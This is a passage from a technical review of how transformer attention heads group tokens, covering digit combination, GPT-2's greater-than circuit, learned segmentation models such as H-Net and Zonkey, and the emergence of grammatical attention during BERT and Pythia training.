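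To keep the digits in order, the model needs unequal weights, separate heads for separate distances, or a relay. In a whole number, the tens digit is always one token before the last digit, and the hundreds digit is always two tokens before it. A previous-token head at the last digit therefore delivers the tens digit, and the model can learn that whatever this head writes belongs in the tens place. Positional heads may therefore do much of the combining of digits, so a high score for linking digits would be even weaker evidence that a head recognizes groups than a high score for linking the pieces of words.

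A result in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) fits this account. The researchers removed the signal about position that a cluster of heads writes. The loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats, and did not rise for the later pieces of split words. The effect is small, equivalent to a relative drop of about 3% in the probability of the correct token. These heads may also help the model keep track of position without carrying the digits themselves.

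### First digits and later digits in Llama 2

In Ferrando and Voita's plot of how much each head and MLP contributes to each token, digits formed two separate clusters, one of first digits and one of later digits. Llama 2's tokenizer makes each digit a separate token, so the model processes the 1 in 1848 with a different mix of components from the 8, 4 and 8 that follow.

The difference is what we would expect if some heads joined digits, but the plot can't confirm that they do. Each point combines all the heads and MLPs in the model, so the difference could come from either. Each head's influence is also totaled over all tokens, which doesn't show where the information came from. A head that is more active at later digits might be reading the earlier digits or the word before the number.

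Ferrando and Voita found subword-merging heads in the same model. These heads may well join digits too, because the analysis treats later digits as later pieces of a word. But Ferrando and Voita give no separate scores for numbers, and a head could pass their test on split words alone. Heads don't always treat digits and pieces of words alike. *First Passage Attention* (2026) describes a head that retains capitalised words and word continuations but no digits, and Ferrando and Voita found other heads in Llama 2 that matter mainly for addition.

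### Comparing years in GPT-2

The best-known study of heads and numbers is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023). They gave GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, prompts such as *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*. The tokenizer splits 1732 into 17 and 32, and a valid ending is a number above 32. They left out years such as 1700, which are single tokens. On average, the model gave valid endings a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

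To find the components responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other connections alone. The replacement values came from prompts in which the first year ended in 01. This identified a circuit of seven heads in the middle and later layers and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, counting from zero. When the circuit received the normal prompts and the rest of the model received the 01 prompts, the difference was still 72.7 points. Swapping the two sets of prompts reduced it to −36.6.

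At the end of the prompt, the heads attend to 32 and write a vector that favours 32 over every other token. The MLPs then raise the probability of numbers above 32. So these heads move only the last two digits of the year, which is all the task requires because the prompt already supplies the second 17. The circuit is good evidence that heads move parts of numbers to where the model uses them, but not that they group those parts.

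Hanna and colleagues also looked for components that prepare the vector at 32 before the later heads read it, and found the first four MLPs and three first-layer heads. The experiment couldn't show whether these heads join 17 to 32, because the normal and replacement prompts had the same century, so it could detect only information about the 32. At least one of the three heads, head 1, may read only the 32 itself, since Kamoda and colleagues found that its attention mostly favors copies of the current token. Patching between 1732 and 1632 would show whether any of the three heads carry the century.

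The list of heads also depends on the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found four of the same heads by replacing the year's ending with another token. When it instead added random noise to the ending's vector, it found a mostly different list, with only two heads in common. The evidence that heads read the ending is stronger. *Beyond Components* (2025) divided three of the heads into simpler parts, and several of these attended strongly to the ending.

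### One quantity or separate digits?

If heads gather the digits, the last token could hold the number as a single quantity or as a list of digits with their places. The errors models make suggest a list. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the correct answer was 833, the model was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 834.

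They then trained probes on the vector at a number's last token, one for each place. Each probe maps the vector to a point on a circle, like the hour hand of a clock with ten hours:

$$\mathrm{circle}(d)=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\;\sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

For numbers up to 2,000, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A similar probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

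The results are better evidence about attention for Mistral than for Llama 3. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, and the token's input vector may already contain the number's digits. In GPT-2, for example, a probe in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) could read the last digit of a single-token number almost perfectly from its input vector. Mistral has a separate token for each digit, so at the final 8 in 1848, information about the other three digits can only have come through attention. In Mistral's best layer, the probes got every test number right. This is strong evidence that attention collects digits and keeps them in order, though it doesn't show which heads are involved.

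In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found much the same for tokens that hold a chunk of digits. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on news sentences into which they had inserted large numbers. From a number's last token, their probe recovered the token just before it 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. A previous-token head could account for the 99%. A more general probe could also sometimes recover ordinary tokens up to five positions later, so carrying earlier tokens forward isn't special to numbers.

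To test whether Llama 3 uses the digits represented in a number's vector, Levy and Geva changed one digit by moving its position halfway round the circle, so that 375 should become 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement, and came close in about half of cases. So the digits in the vector have some effect, but the model probably has other information about the number too. All the numbers were single tokens, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses a representation made by joining digits.

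An experiment in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) tests whether a model uses the vector at a number's last digit as a summary of the whole number. Mistral 7B had to add 5678 and 1234, and the researchers replaced the vector at the 8 with the one from the last digit of 9999. A probe could read the value 9999 from the new vector, but the model behaved as if the first number were 5679 rather than 9999. It took only the last digit from the last token and apparently read the others from their own tokens.

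This is an important difference from split words, where later processing relies heavily on the last piece's vector. The result for numbers comes from a single addition problem, and a model might use the combined number for something other than addition, such as recognising 1848 as a year of revolutions. But it shows that a probe's success at the last token is weak evidence that the model treats the number as a unit.

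Models also separate the digits of numbers that the tokenizer keeps whole. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for groups of MLP neurons that each respond to one digit position, such as the units. In one example, the model was adding 347 and 231, and copying in the units neurons' activations from a sum that makes 773 changed the answer from 578 to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such patches changed only the intended digit in 33–68.5% of additions, depending on the position. The groups were large, together covering about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer.

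Part of the reason may be how a model has to write its answers. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models to add three-digit numbers written in reverse, with separate tokenizers for input and output. Just before the answer, probes could recover only the next digit from models that wrote one digit at a time, but could recover all three by the last layer from models that wrote the answer as one token. The input tokenizer made almost no difference. However, the probes tested for the result of a sum, so the finding may not apply to numbers that a model only reads.

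### The missing experiment on heads

Recent patching studies come close to identifying heads that join digits, but they were designed to answer other questions. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that in GPT-J, a model from 2021, 20 of the 448 heads accounted for 84% of the total effect of attention at the last token of an addition problem. Five of these heads helped to write the answer, and most of the 20 moved the two inputs to the last token. Moving whole numbers between parts of a problem is different from joining the digits within a number. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) removed attention from a chosen layer onwards, which can show when the model stops needing attention but not which heads it needed.

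Busigin and Pinter's method for split words would also suit numbers. Researchers could give a model with single-digit tokens a prompt such as *12345 red, 17345 blue, 12345* and check whether it continues with *red*. The model makes this prediction at the final 5, so information about the 2 has to reach that token through attention. They could then run the same prompt with 17345 at the end and copy one head's output at the last digit from that run into the first. If the head carries the second digit, this should push the prediction towards *blue*. Replacing 17345 with 13245, which has the same digits as 12345 in a different order, would test whether the heads preserve order.

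As with split words, the experiment would also have to measure the same heads at the first digit of each number and in ordinary text, to rule out previous-token heads. Researchers could then remove the best candidates, separately and together, and compare how much performance drops on long numbers, split words and single-token words. If it dropped equally on long numbers and split words, the model would probably be using the same heads for both.

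## What groups appear when a model is built to learn them?

When a model has explicit groups, their contents depend on how it forms them. Models that sort tokens into groups mostly learn categories, such as punctuation or determiners. Models that learn where to cut a text form groups that are closer to words, at least for part of their training. The designer's settings for the number and size of the groups strongly affect both results.

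### Heads that read fixed-length sequences

The simplest approach is to let a head attend to several tokens as one item. Nguyen and Joty (2018), in *Phrase-Based Attentions*, did this in a model that translated between English and German. In one version, half of the eight heads in each layer attended to single tokens as usual, and the other half attended to pairs of neighbouring tokens, with each pair represented by one vector. This raised the English-to-German BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 26.07 to between 26.60 and 26.78. A version in which pairs could also attend to other pairs reached 27.40. Models without any single-token attention did worse than the original.

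In another version, every head could attend to either single tokens or pairs. Pairs received 94% to nearly 100% of the attention in layers 2 to 4, but 14% in the last layer and none in the first. A pair was any two neighbouring tokens, so the example sentence's pairs include *press mocked* and *ost* + *erous* as well as *the press*. Nguyen and Joty measured how much attention pairs received, not which pairs received it, so the result doesn't show a preference for real phrases. A pair's vector also contains information about both of its tokens, which could make it more useful than a single token's vector whether or not the two form a unit.

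### How Focus sorts tokens

Focus, the system that Yao and colleagues described in April 2026, gives each attention layer one learned reference vector, or centroid, for every group. The system first shrinks a token's vector $h_i$ with a learned matrix $W$, then compares the result with all the centroids, which form the rows of a matrix $C$:

$$g_i=\mathrm{normalize}\!\left(\frac{h_iW C^{\top}}{\tau}\right)$$

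The result $g_i$ contains the token's share in each group, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates that share in fewer groups. Shrinking each token to 16 numbers worked as well as keeping 128, so the grouping evidently relies on fairly simple properties of the token.

The groups then change the attention scores between distant tokens:

$$s_{ij}=\begin{cases}q_i\cdot k_j & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are close}\\ (q_i\cdot k_j)\;\sigma(\lambda\, g_i\cdot g_j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

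Here $q_i\cdot k_j$ is the ordinary score, $\lambda$ controls the strength of the gate, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. By default, "close" means within 128 tokens.

If $\sigma$ is the usual logistic function, the published formula for this gate halves the score between two tokens that share no group, because $g_i\cdot g_j$ is 0 and $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. A score of 8 falls to 4, but a score of −4 rises to −2, which gives the pair more attention. Yao and colleagues write that the gate removes the link between distant tokens in different groups, but this happens only when the trained model is in use. Each token then keeps just its strongest groups, and the system skips distant pairs that have none in common.

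Training tends to push all the tokens into one group, because a model can usually reduce its training loss by attending to more tokens, and no attention is blocked within a group. Penalties for unbalanced groups failed to stop this. Yao and colleagues therefore used Sinkhorn normalization, which rescales the table of scores between tokens and groups in two alternating steps. One step gives every group the same total, and the other makes each token's shares sum to 1. By default, the system repeats both steps ten times.

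For example, suppose there are two groups, A and B, and four tokens that all initially prefer A:

| Token | Share in group A before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| a | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The punctuation marks end up in B because they matched A less strongly than the articles did. The procedure would tend to produce groups of equal size even if the text contained no natural categories.

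When the model had eight groups, each held 10–16% of the tokens. Yao and colleagues describe six of them. Three are the punctuation, determiners and prepositions mentioned earlier. The other three are connectives such as *who* and *and*, verbs mixed with pronouns, and content words such as *freedom* and *home*. The examples include 55 commas and 38 occurrences of *the*, which suggests that the sample had at most about a thousand tokens.

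These groups are categories rather than units such as words or phrases, and they apply to a whole layer rather than a single head. In one passage, *Henry* was in the same group as *Walker*, which appeared 754 tokens later. Yao and colleagues call this entity tracking, but a group that collected names would link any two names, whether or not they belonged to the same person.

Having eight groups may also have helped produce such tidy categories. Punctuation, determiners and prepositions each make up very roughly a tenth of ordinary English text, so each fits a group that has to hold about an eighth of the tokens. The categories would have to be broader with four groups and narrower with 32. Yao and colleagues trained versions with four and 32 groups too, but describe the groups' contents only for the version with eight.

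### Does Focus need its groups?

The balance between groups comes from the Sinkhorn normalization constraint, not from the language. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of the model without it, one group contained 99.4% of the tokens, compared with 15.9% for the largest group when they used it.

They also varied the number of balancing rounds in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, which they fine-tuned on books. The table shows the effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error that is lower for better models:

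| Rounds of balancing | Tokens in the largest group | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 29.9 |
| 5 | 75% | 30.2 |
| 10 | 20% | 30.3 |
| 20 | 14% | 30.2 |

The fine-tuned model predicted text equally well with eight balanced groups and with nearly all its tokens in one group. Perplexity stayed between 29.9 and 30.5 across all 16 configurations, which also varied the number of groups, the local window and $\tau$, so the model's quality doesn't depend on the groups.

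This result also casts doubt on one of the paper's main claims, that Focus improves perplexity by blocking irrelevant links. Focus reached a perplexity of 30.3, compared with 31.4 for the same model fine-tuned with ordinary attention. But the version with 97% of its tokens in one group blocks almost nothing, and it scored 29.9. The improvement probably comes from something else in the setup. One possible source is the balancing step, which, as described, uses all the tokens in the text, including later ones. A token's group could then carry a little information about what comes next, which a GPT-style model isn't supposed to have.

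The groups do matter when the system uses them to remove links. In Mistral 7B with four groups, limiting each token to one group raised perplexity from 10.8 to 16.2, and allowing two groups brought it down to 11.6. With three groups per token, perplexity returned to 10.8, but only because any two tokens that each belong to three of the four groups share at least one, so no links are removed. To show that linguistic categories are a good basis for choosing links, Yao and colleagues would need to compare these results with results from random groups of the same sizes.

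### Categories in other models

Other designs that sort tokens by their content give similar results. The best-known forerunner of Focus is the Routing Transformer of 2021, which also allows attention only between tokens assigned to the same centroid. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), the Routing Transformer also keeps its groups balanced, by giving each centroid roughly the same number of tokens.

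*Gaussian Mixture Attention* (Huang and Raza, 2026) provides a much better test of what such groups contain. In its model, each token belongs to 128 learned groups to varying degrees. Each group has a shared memory slot, and tokens write to and read from these slots instead of attending to each other directly. Huang and Raza assigned each of 65,536 tokens of Wikipedia text to its strongest group in the last layer, then compared the groups with categories such as punctuation, numbers, capitalised words and pieces of words.

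The groups had an average purity of 0.483, compared with 0.293 when Huang and Raza shuffled the category labels. The groups match these categories better than chance, but only loosely. The 96% for punctuation in Focus isn't comparable, because it describes a single group. Even a group made up entirely of word pieces would put *ost* together with pieces of unrelated words, whereas a subword-merging head connects *ost* to *prep*.

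Huang and Raza averaged each token's group shares over the layer's eight heads, so the scores don't describe individual heads. Because group 5 in one head may be unrelated to group 5 in another, averaging could hide heads with much clearer groups. Huang and Raza leave the analysis of single heads to future work.

*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) describes a model that sends tokens through different modules instead of one fixed sequence of layers. In two example paragraphs, an early router sorted tokens by category, sending punctuation marks to one module, pieces of words to another, and words with similar meanings to a third.

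### Heads that keep some tokens and drop others

*First Passage Attention*, from October 2026, describes a design that does work head by head. Each head learns how long every token remains available to later ones. It does this by adding a penalty to the attention score that token $t$ gives to an earlier token $s$:

$$b_{ts}=\beta\,\min\!\Big(0,\;\min_{s<u\le t}\phi_u-\psi_s\Big)$$

The head calculates a level $\psi_s$ for the earlier token and a value $\phi_u$ for every token after it. There is no penalty while these values stay at or above the level. If any fall below it, the penalty is the largest shortfall times a learned strength $\beta$. The penalty can grow as more tokens follow, but it can't shrink.

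Suppose that in one head *press* has a level of 1, the second *the* has a level of 3, and the lowest value after both of them is 2. *Press* gets no penalty, but with $\beta=4$, *the* gets a penalty of 4, which multiplies its weight by $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The head nearly removes the newer token and keeps the older one, which a mechanism that only fades tokens with age can't do.

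The author trained a language model of this kind with 144 heads and 110 million parameters. In one first-layer head, 93% of capitalised words and 83% of word continuations were still available 256 tokens later, but no digits were. In a news report, the same head dropped articles, prepositions and punctuation almost immediately and kept content words such as *said* and *page*.

These are again categories. A head that keeps both capitalised words and word continuations would preserve many names that the tokenizer splits, so it might be keeping names as units. But the percentages are averages for each class, so they don't show whether the pieces of one name stay or disappear together. Also, a token without a penalty is available to the head, but the head may never attend to it.

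The author chose this head by inspection, in an exploratory analysis that used 12 stretches of text and a model trained only once. It therefore shows only what a head can learn. Most heads in the model were much simpler. In 90 of the 144 heads, tokens typically stayed available for fewer than 64 positions, and each new token removed about one old token on average, much as a sliding window would.

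A few heads did drop runs of adjacent tokens at a boundary, which is closer to grouping by unit. In computer code, one head dropped nine tokens at once at the end of a statement. Nine other heads kept at least 80% of the tokens in the current document and at most 5% of those from earlier documents. Documents are easy to separate, though, because special tokens mark their beginnings and ends in the training text.

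The model makes some use of its ability to drop newer tokens before older ones. Forcing every head to keep only an unbroken run of the most recent tokens raised the loss by 0.032 nats, which raises perplexity by about 3%. That test changed all the heads together, so it doesn't show whether the head that keeps capitalised words is useful.

### Models that learn where to cut

A model that divides text into segments can only group adjacent characters or tokens, so its groups could be linguistic units. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, which replaces the tokenizer with its own segmentation. H-Net reads bytes (roughly one per letter in English), predicts where each segment begins using a separate component rather than attention heads, and processes most of the text one segment at a time.

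With one stage of segmentation, H-Net cut text mostly at spaces. With two stages, it also formed larger segments, like *the backbone* and *such as*. When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from a text, H-Net still often cut between words, so it wasn't relying only on spaces. These observations come from example texts, and the paper doesn't include a score for how well the cuts match word or phrase boundaries.

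Unlike in Focus, the placement of these groups clearly affects the model's quality. The following results are for models with the same training data and computing budget, where lower numbers mean better predictions:

| Where the model cuts | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Every six bytes | 0.780 |
| At spaces and similar characters | 0.755 |
| Learned cuts, one stage | 0.755 |
| Learned cuts, two stages | 0.743 |

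Cutting text at word boundaries works much better than cutting it at regular intervals. A single stage of learned cuts does only as well as cutting at word boundaries, which is what we would expect if the learned cuts mostly fall at spaces.

Word boundaries may be useful mainly because the start of a word is hard to predict, while the rest is often obvious after the first few letters. *SOMBRERO* (2026) evaluates where models like H-Net cut text by checking whether the cuts fall at hard-to-predict bytes. It does not compare the cuts to linguistic units. A model could place its cuts based on predictability alone and still cut at most of the spaces between words.

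The one study with boundary scores for H-Net is on Persian. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-Net++*, annotated the morphemes in 2,000 sentences and reported a boundary F1 of 73.8 for their extended model and 68.4 for the original H-Net. They call the alignment unsupervised, but their training loss includes a term that pulls cuts towards morpheme boundaries found by a rule-based program. The original H-Net apparently lacks that term, so its score is the more relevant one.

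Their baseline F1 of 31.2, for a model that cuts the text every 256 bytes, is also hard to believe. If Persian has a morpheme boundary about every ten bytes, such a model could find only about 4% of the boundaries, and its F1 could not exceed about 8. The scoring may have been more lenient than usual, which would inflate the other scores too.

### Words that appear and then break up

Rozental (2026), in *Zonkey*, followed a model's cuts throughout training. Zonkey reads single characters and compresses each segment into one vector, from which it has to write the segment out again. The version that Rozental tested has about 120 million parameters and learned from the openings of English Wikipedia articles, without being shown which strings are words. On 1,000 articles that it had not trained on, the cuts changed as follows:

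| Training step | Cuts inside words | Segments that are exactly one word | F1 against cutting at every space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1.4% | 74% | 0.826 |
| 150,000 | 1.5% | 72% | 0.804 |
| 175,000 | 15.1% | 42% | 0.585 |
| 480,000 | 17.4% | 38% | 0.545 |

By step 25,000, 97% of the cuts were at the edges of words. Over about a thousand steps around step 160,000, the model began to cut long words, as in *ele* + *ctoral* and *Pal* + *merston*, and to merge short ones, as in *of the*. In the end, it cut 65% of words with 11 or more letters but only 6% of those with two to six.

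The final F1 understates the match, because about 20% of the cuts fell just after a space instead of just before it, and these apparently counted as errors. Roughly four in five cuts were still at the edge of a word. The same number of cuts placed at random scored an F1 of 0.15.

The constraints on segment length probably contributed to the new pattern. Zonkey's training penalises very short and very long segments and sets a target of one cut every 6.8 characters. The early segments averaged about 7.5 characters, and after the change the average moved close to the target. Words vary a lot in length, so a model trained to produce segments of similar length has to cut some words and merge others. But this doesn't explain why the model first kept to words for 150,000 steps. Rozental doesn't know what triggered the change, but notes that it came shortly after the model's first full pass through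 its training text.

*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives a similar example from H-Net. With a fixed target rate, the model cut *checking* into *ch* and *ecking* and split *model* across three segments. A version with an adaptive target kept both words whole. These two examples are weak evidence that fixed rates can break up words that a model would otherwise keep together.

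Zonkey also combines its segments into larger ones of about 54 characters. Rozental calls these "phrases" for convenience but found that they don't follow syntax. At step 25,000, 24% of their boundaries came after a punctuation mark or line break, somewhat more than the 14–17% expected by chance. That share fell to 7% by the end of training.

### Segments that a decoder can reconstruct

*ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) starts from ordinary tokens and chooses segments by how much text a single vector can hold. An encoder produces a vector at each token, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the text from that vector, working backwards. In the strictest version, the segment extends back to the decoder's first mistake, and the procedure repeats from there. The segments averaged 6.5 tokens in one test on Wikipedia text.

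When Li encoded and decoded each segment separately, 91% of the tokens were in segments that the decoder reproduced perfectly, compared with 62% for the same number of random cuts. This shows that the positions of the cuts matter for reconstruction. However, Li chose the segments because the decoder could reconstruct them, so we would expect them to do better on this test.

The segments could still be linguistic units, since fixed expressions and the pieces of common words should be easy to reconstruct. But in 28% of cases the segment was a single token, often for the technical reason that the decoder has to guess the last token before it has reconstructed any of the others. Li doesn't claim that the segments match linguistic structure and leaves that question to future work. A first test would compare the segment boundaries with word and phrase boundaries, using random segments with the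 same distribution of lengths as a baseline.

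## When do these groupings form, and does the model need them?

Attention heads start with random weights, and many settle into distinct roles early in training, sometimes abruptly. BERT learns grammar less well when its training discourages attention between grammatically linked words. This is better evidence that such attention is useful than finding heads in a trained model that match grammatical relations, but it doesn't show that a model needs a separate head for each relation. In GPT-style models, the heads responsible for a grammatical task can change long after the model has learned the task.

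### How heads separate

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked all 16 heads of a small GPT-style model with two layers and no MLPs through training. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer common sequences. After that it formed previous-token heads, and finally induction heads.

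The team wanted to track heads without deciding in advance what each one does, so they measured each head's complexity:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big)$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the model's current weights and $\ell_n$ for its average loss on $n$ texts. The method makes many small random changes to the weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and averages the resulting loss. The constant $n\beta$, set to 30, determines how strongly the method favours low loss. In theory, a weight adds 1/2 to the score if the loss rises with the square of any change to it, and nothing if changing it has no effect. A high score therefore means that many weights must be set precisely. The measure is "refined" when researchers change only one head's weights, or calculate the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code.

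The heads' scores followed similar curves at first, then diverged. An algorithm grouped the curves without information about the heads' behaviour, and the groups matched the heads' roles: two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads, and eleven heads that mainly handle common sequences. In the second layer, heads with higher scores had memorised more sequences.

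Each layer has only eight curves, and the team chose the number of groups by eye, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. The method also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, so the team trusts the ranking of the scores more than their values. But the same groups appeared in three other training runs, with a few exceptions.

### Labelling a head by the damage

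To label each head, Wang and colleagues used the 1,000 predictions that its ablation hurt most. A program checked these for repeated sequences, matching brackets and other common patterns, and the team inspected the results by hand. These are four of the heads in the second layer:

| Head | Predictions that its removal hurt most |
|---|---|
| 0 | Prices and large numbers, hyphenated phrases (*first-ever*, *year-ago*), *[number] [timespan] ago* |
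| 3 | *neither … nor*, *most … ever*, abbreviations such as *N.A.S.A.* |
| 4 | *prevent … from*, *keep … safe*, phrases common in news reports |
| 5 | Closing brackets and quotation marks |

This method shows which predictions depend on a head, while attention weights show which tokens the head attends to. For brackets, an attention plot would reveal what head 5 does, because it attends mainly to the opening bracket. Removing head 7 of the first layer hurts similar predictions, but a plot would probably not explain what that head does, because its attention is spread out.

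The method has its own bias, since the 1,000 worst cases may not be typical of what a head does. It also still relies partly on attention, because the program treats the most-attended token as the start of a common sequence.

The same head, head 0, helps with prices, hyphenated phrases and *two years ago*, all units that a linguist would recognise, and with words common in legal and historical texts, such as *defamation*. All of these have endings that are easy to predict. A head can make *ago* more likely after *two years* without representing the three words as a phrase.

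Some functions also moved between heads during training. At step 8,500 of about 50,000, head 0 of the first layer helped to predict *ago* in phrases like *one year ago*. By the end of training, head 0 of the second layer did this instead, and the first-layer head helped only when *ago* completed a word, as in *Santiago* and *archipelago*. The two heads seem to have divided words from phrases. The tokenizer may have made this division easy, since *ago* normally has a space before it only when it is a separate word.

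### A sudden rise in grammatical attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* tests much more directly whether a grouping that matches grammar is useful. Angelica Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch with three random seeds. Throughout training, they scored the best head for each grammatical relation, as Clark and colleagues had done for the finished BERT, and combined these scores into one. The combined score rose abruptly during a steep fall in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

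Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a grammar test made up of sentence pairs such as *These patients do respect themselves* and *These patients do respect himself*. To get a pair right, the model must give the grammatical sentence a higher score. Both jumps also appeared in continuous measures, such as the average attention weight on the linked word, so they aren't a side effect of counting answers as right or wrong.

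The order suggests that grammatical attention helps the model learn grammar, but the two could also have a common cause. Across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, the attention score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy or with the loss. Those models may have been too similar for a correlation to show.

### Training BERT without it

Chen's team therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss for every pair of grammatically linked words:

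$$L=L_{\text{BERT}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}}\Big(\max_h\alpha^h_{ij}+\max_h\alpha^h_{ji}\Big)$$

The term takes the largest weight that any head $h$ in the model gives to the link in each direction. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds:

| Grammatical attention | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
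|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The loss is a poor guide to whether the model needs this attention, because it rose under both the penalty and the reward. Either one adds a second training objective that can conflict with predicting words. Accuracy on BLiMP fell only under the penalty, which is good evidence that attention between linked words helps BERT learn grammar.

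On BLiMP, the penalised model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing (which would score 0.50), so the paper's claim that this attention is necessary for grammatical abilities is too strong for the benchmark as a whole. Rewarding the attention didn't raise BLiMP accuracy either, so beyond some point a closer match between heads and grammar evidently brings no benefit.

Penalising grammatical attention only briefly gave a slightly better model. Loss fell from 1.77 to 1.75, a statistically significant change, but the improvement on BLiMP was not significant, and the advantages faded with longer training. Grammatical attention also appeared sooner and rose more sharply once the team removed the penalty. The team thinks the model used the first 3,000 steps to learn another useful strategy, which relies more on distant context and less on word order. In normal training, grammatical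 attention rises sharply only after step 10,000, so the brief penalty discouraged an early tendency rather than removing an established structure.

The effect of removing the penalty depended heavily on timing. When the penalty stayed in place, the alternative strategy took hold at around step 6,000. When the team removed the penalty well after that, the sharp rise in grammatical attention never came. Removing it while the alternative strategy was taking hold produced the worst models.

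The experiment doesn't show whether BERT needs specialised heads. The penalty discourages every head from linking a verb strongly to its object, so it might harm a model that normally spreads this link over many heads just as much as one with a single object head.

The other question is how much of the effect comes from grammar and how much from distance. Linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. In the penalised model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. The team acknowledges that the penalty may have affected something closely associated with grammatical attention. Penalising attention between *unlinked* words at the same distances would help separate the two effects.

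### How much text it takes

In ordinary training, a model that has trained for longer has also read more text. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated training time from the amount of text by training small BERT models on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 short passages. Grammatical attention rose sharply over a narrow range of dataset sizes. With less text than that, the models overfitted before it could appear. The four most common grammatical relations emerged at about the same dataset size, which suggests that BERT doesn't learn them one by one.

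They also analysed a simplified attention model mathematically. With little data and weak regularisation, its heads came to differ by fitting accidents of the training examples rather than real patterns in the data. Different attention patterns therefore don't prove that heads have useful functions.

### The same rise in GPT-style models

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) looked for the same development in Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Grammatical attention jumped after about 512 million tokens of training, and BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterwards. Induction heads appeared later, between one and two billion tokens.

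They also trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a similar penalty. Grammatical attention was close to zero by the end of training, and BLiMP accuracy fell as the penalty got stronger. So the main result also holds in GPT-style models, at least very small ones. But the penalised models' predictions generally matched human reading times better, so grammatical attention doesn't improve everything researchers might want from a model.

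Previous-token heads could explain part of the jump in Pythia's grammar score. The score ignores the direction of links, so a previous-token head gets credit whenever two linked words are neighbours. In Wang and colleagues' model, previous-token heads formed shortly before the induction heads that depend on them, and the jump in Pythia's score comes at a similar point in the sequence. Comparing the score after the jump with the score of the best fixed offset for each relation would show how much of it comes from position alone. The same check would be useful for BERT.

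### When the work moves to another head

Subject-verb agreement shows more clearly what larger GPT-style models need. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed one training run of Pythia 1B and ten of Pythia 410M. It tested the models on pairs such as *The key to the cabinet* and *The keys to the cabinet*, which should continue with *is* and *are* respectively. A pair counted as correct only if the model preferred the right verb for both phrases.

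Through step 512, every model got fewer than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the median for the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and Pythia 1B scored 99.0%. Accuracy then stayed fairly stable, but the heads responsible changed. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information at first. From step 18,000 until the end, a head in layer 13 was the most important. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

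The final model relies heavily on that one head. The team measured the model's preference for the correct verb as the difference between the two verbs' log probabilities. Replacing the head's output with its average reduced this difference from 3.48 to 1.15, a drop of 67%. Nearly all of the head's effect came from a single direction in its output that distinguishes singular from plural.

So the model needs some head to carry the subject's number, but which head does so can change. At *cabinet*, where the model has to predict the verb, this head can supply the fact that *key* is singular without representing the whole phrase *the key to the cabinet*. However, something in the model still has to identify *key* rather than *cabinet* as the subject, and that step might depend on phrase structure.

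### Do heads join words before they follow phrases?

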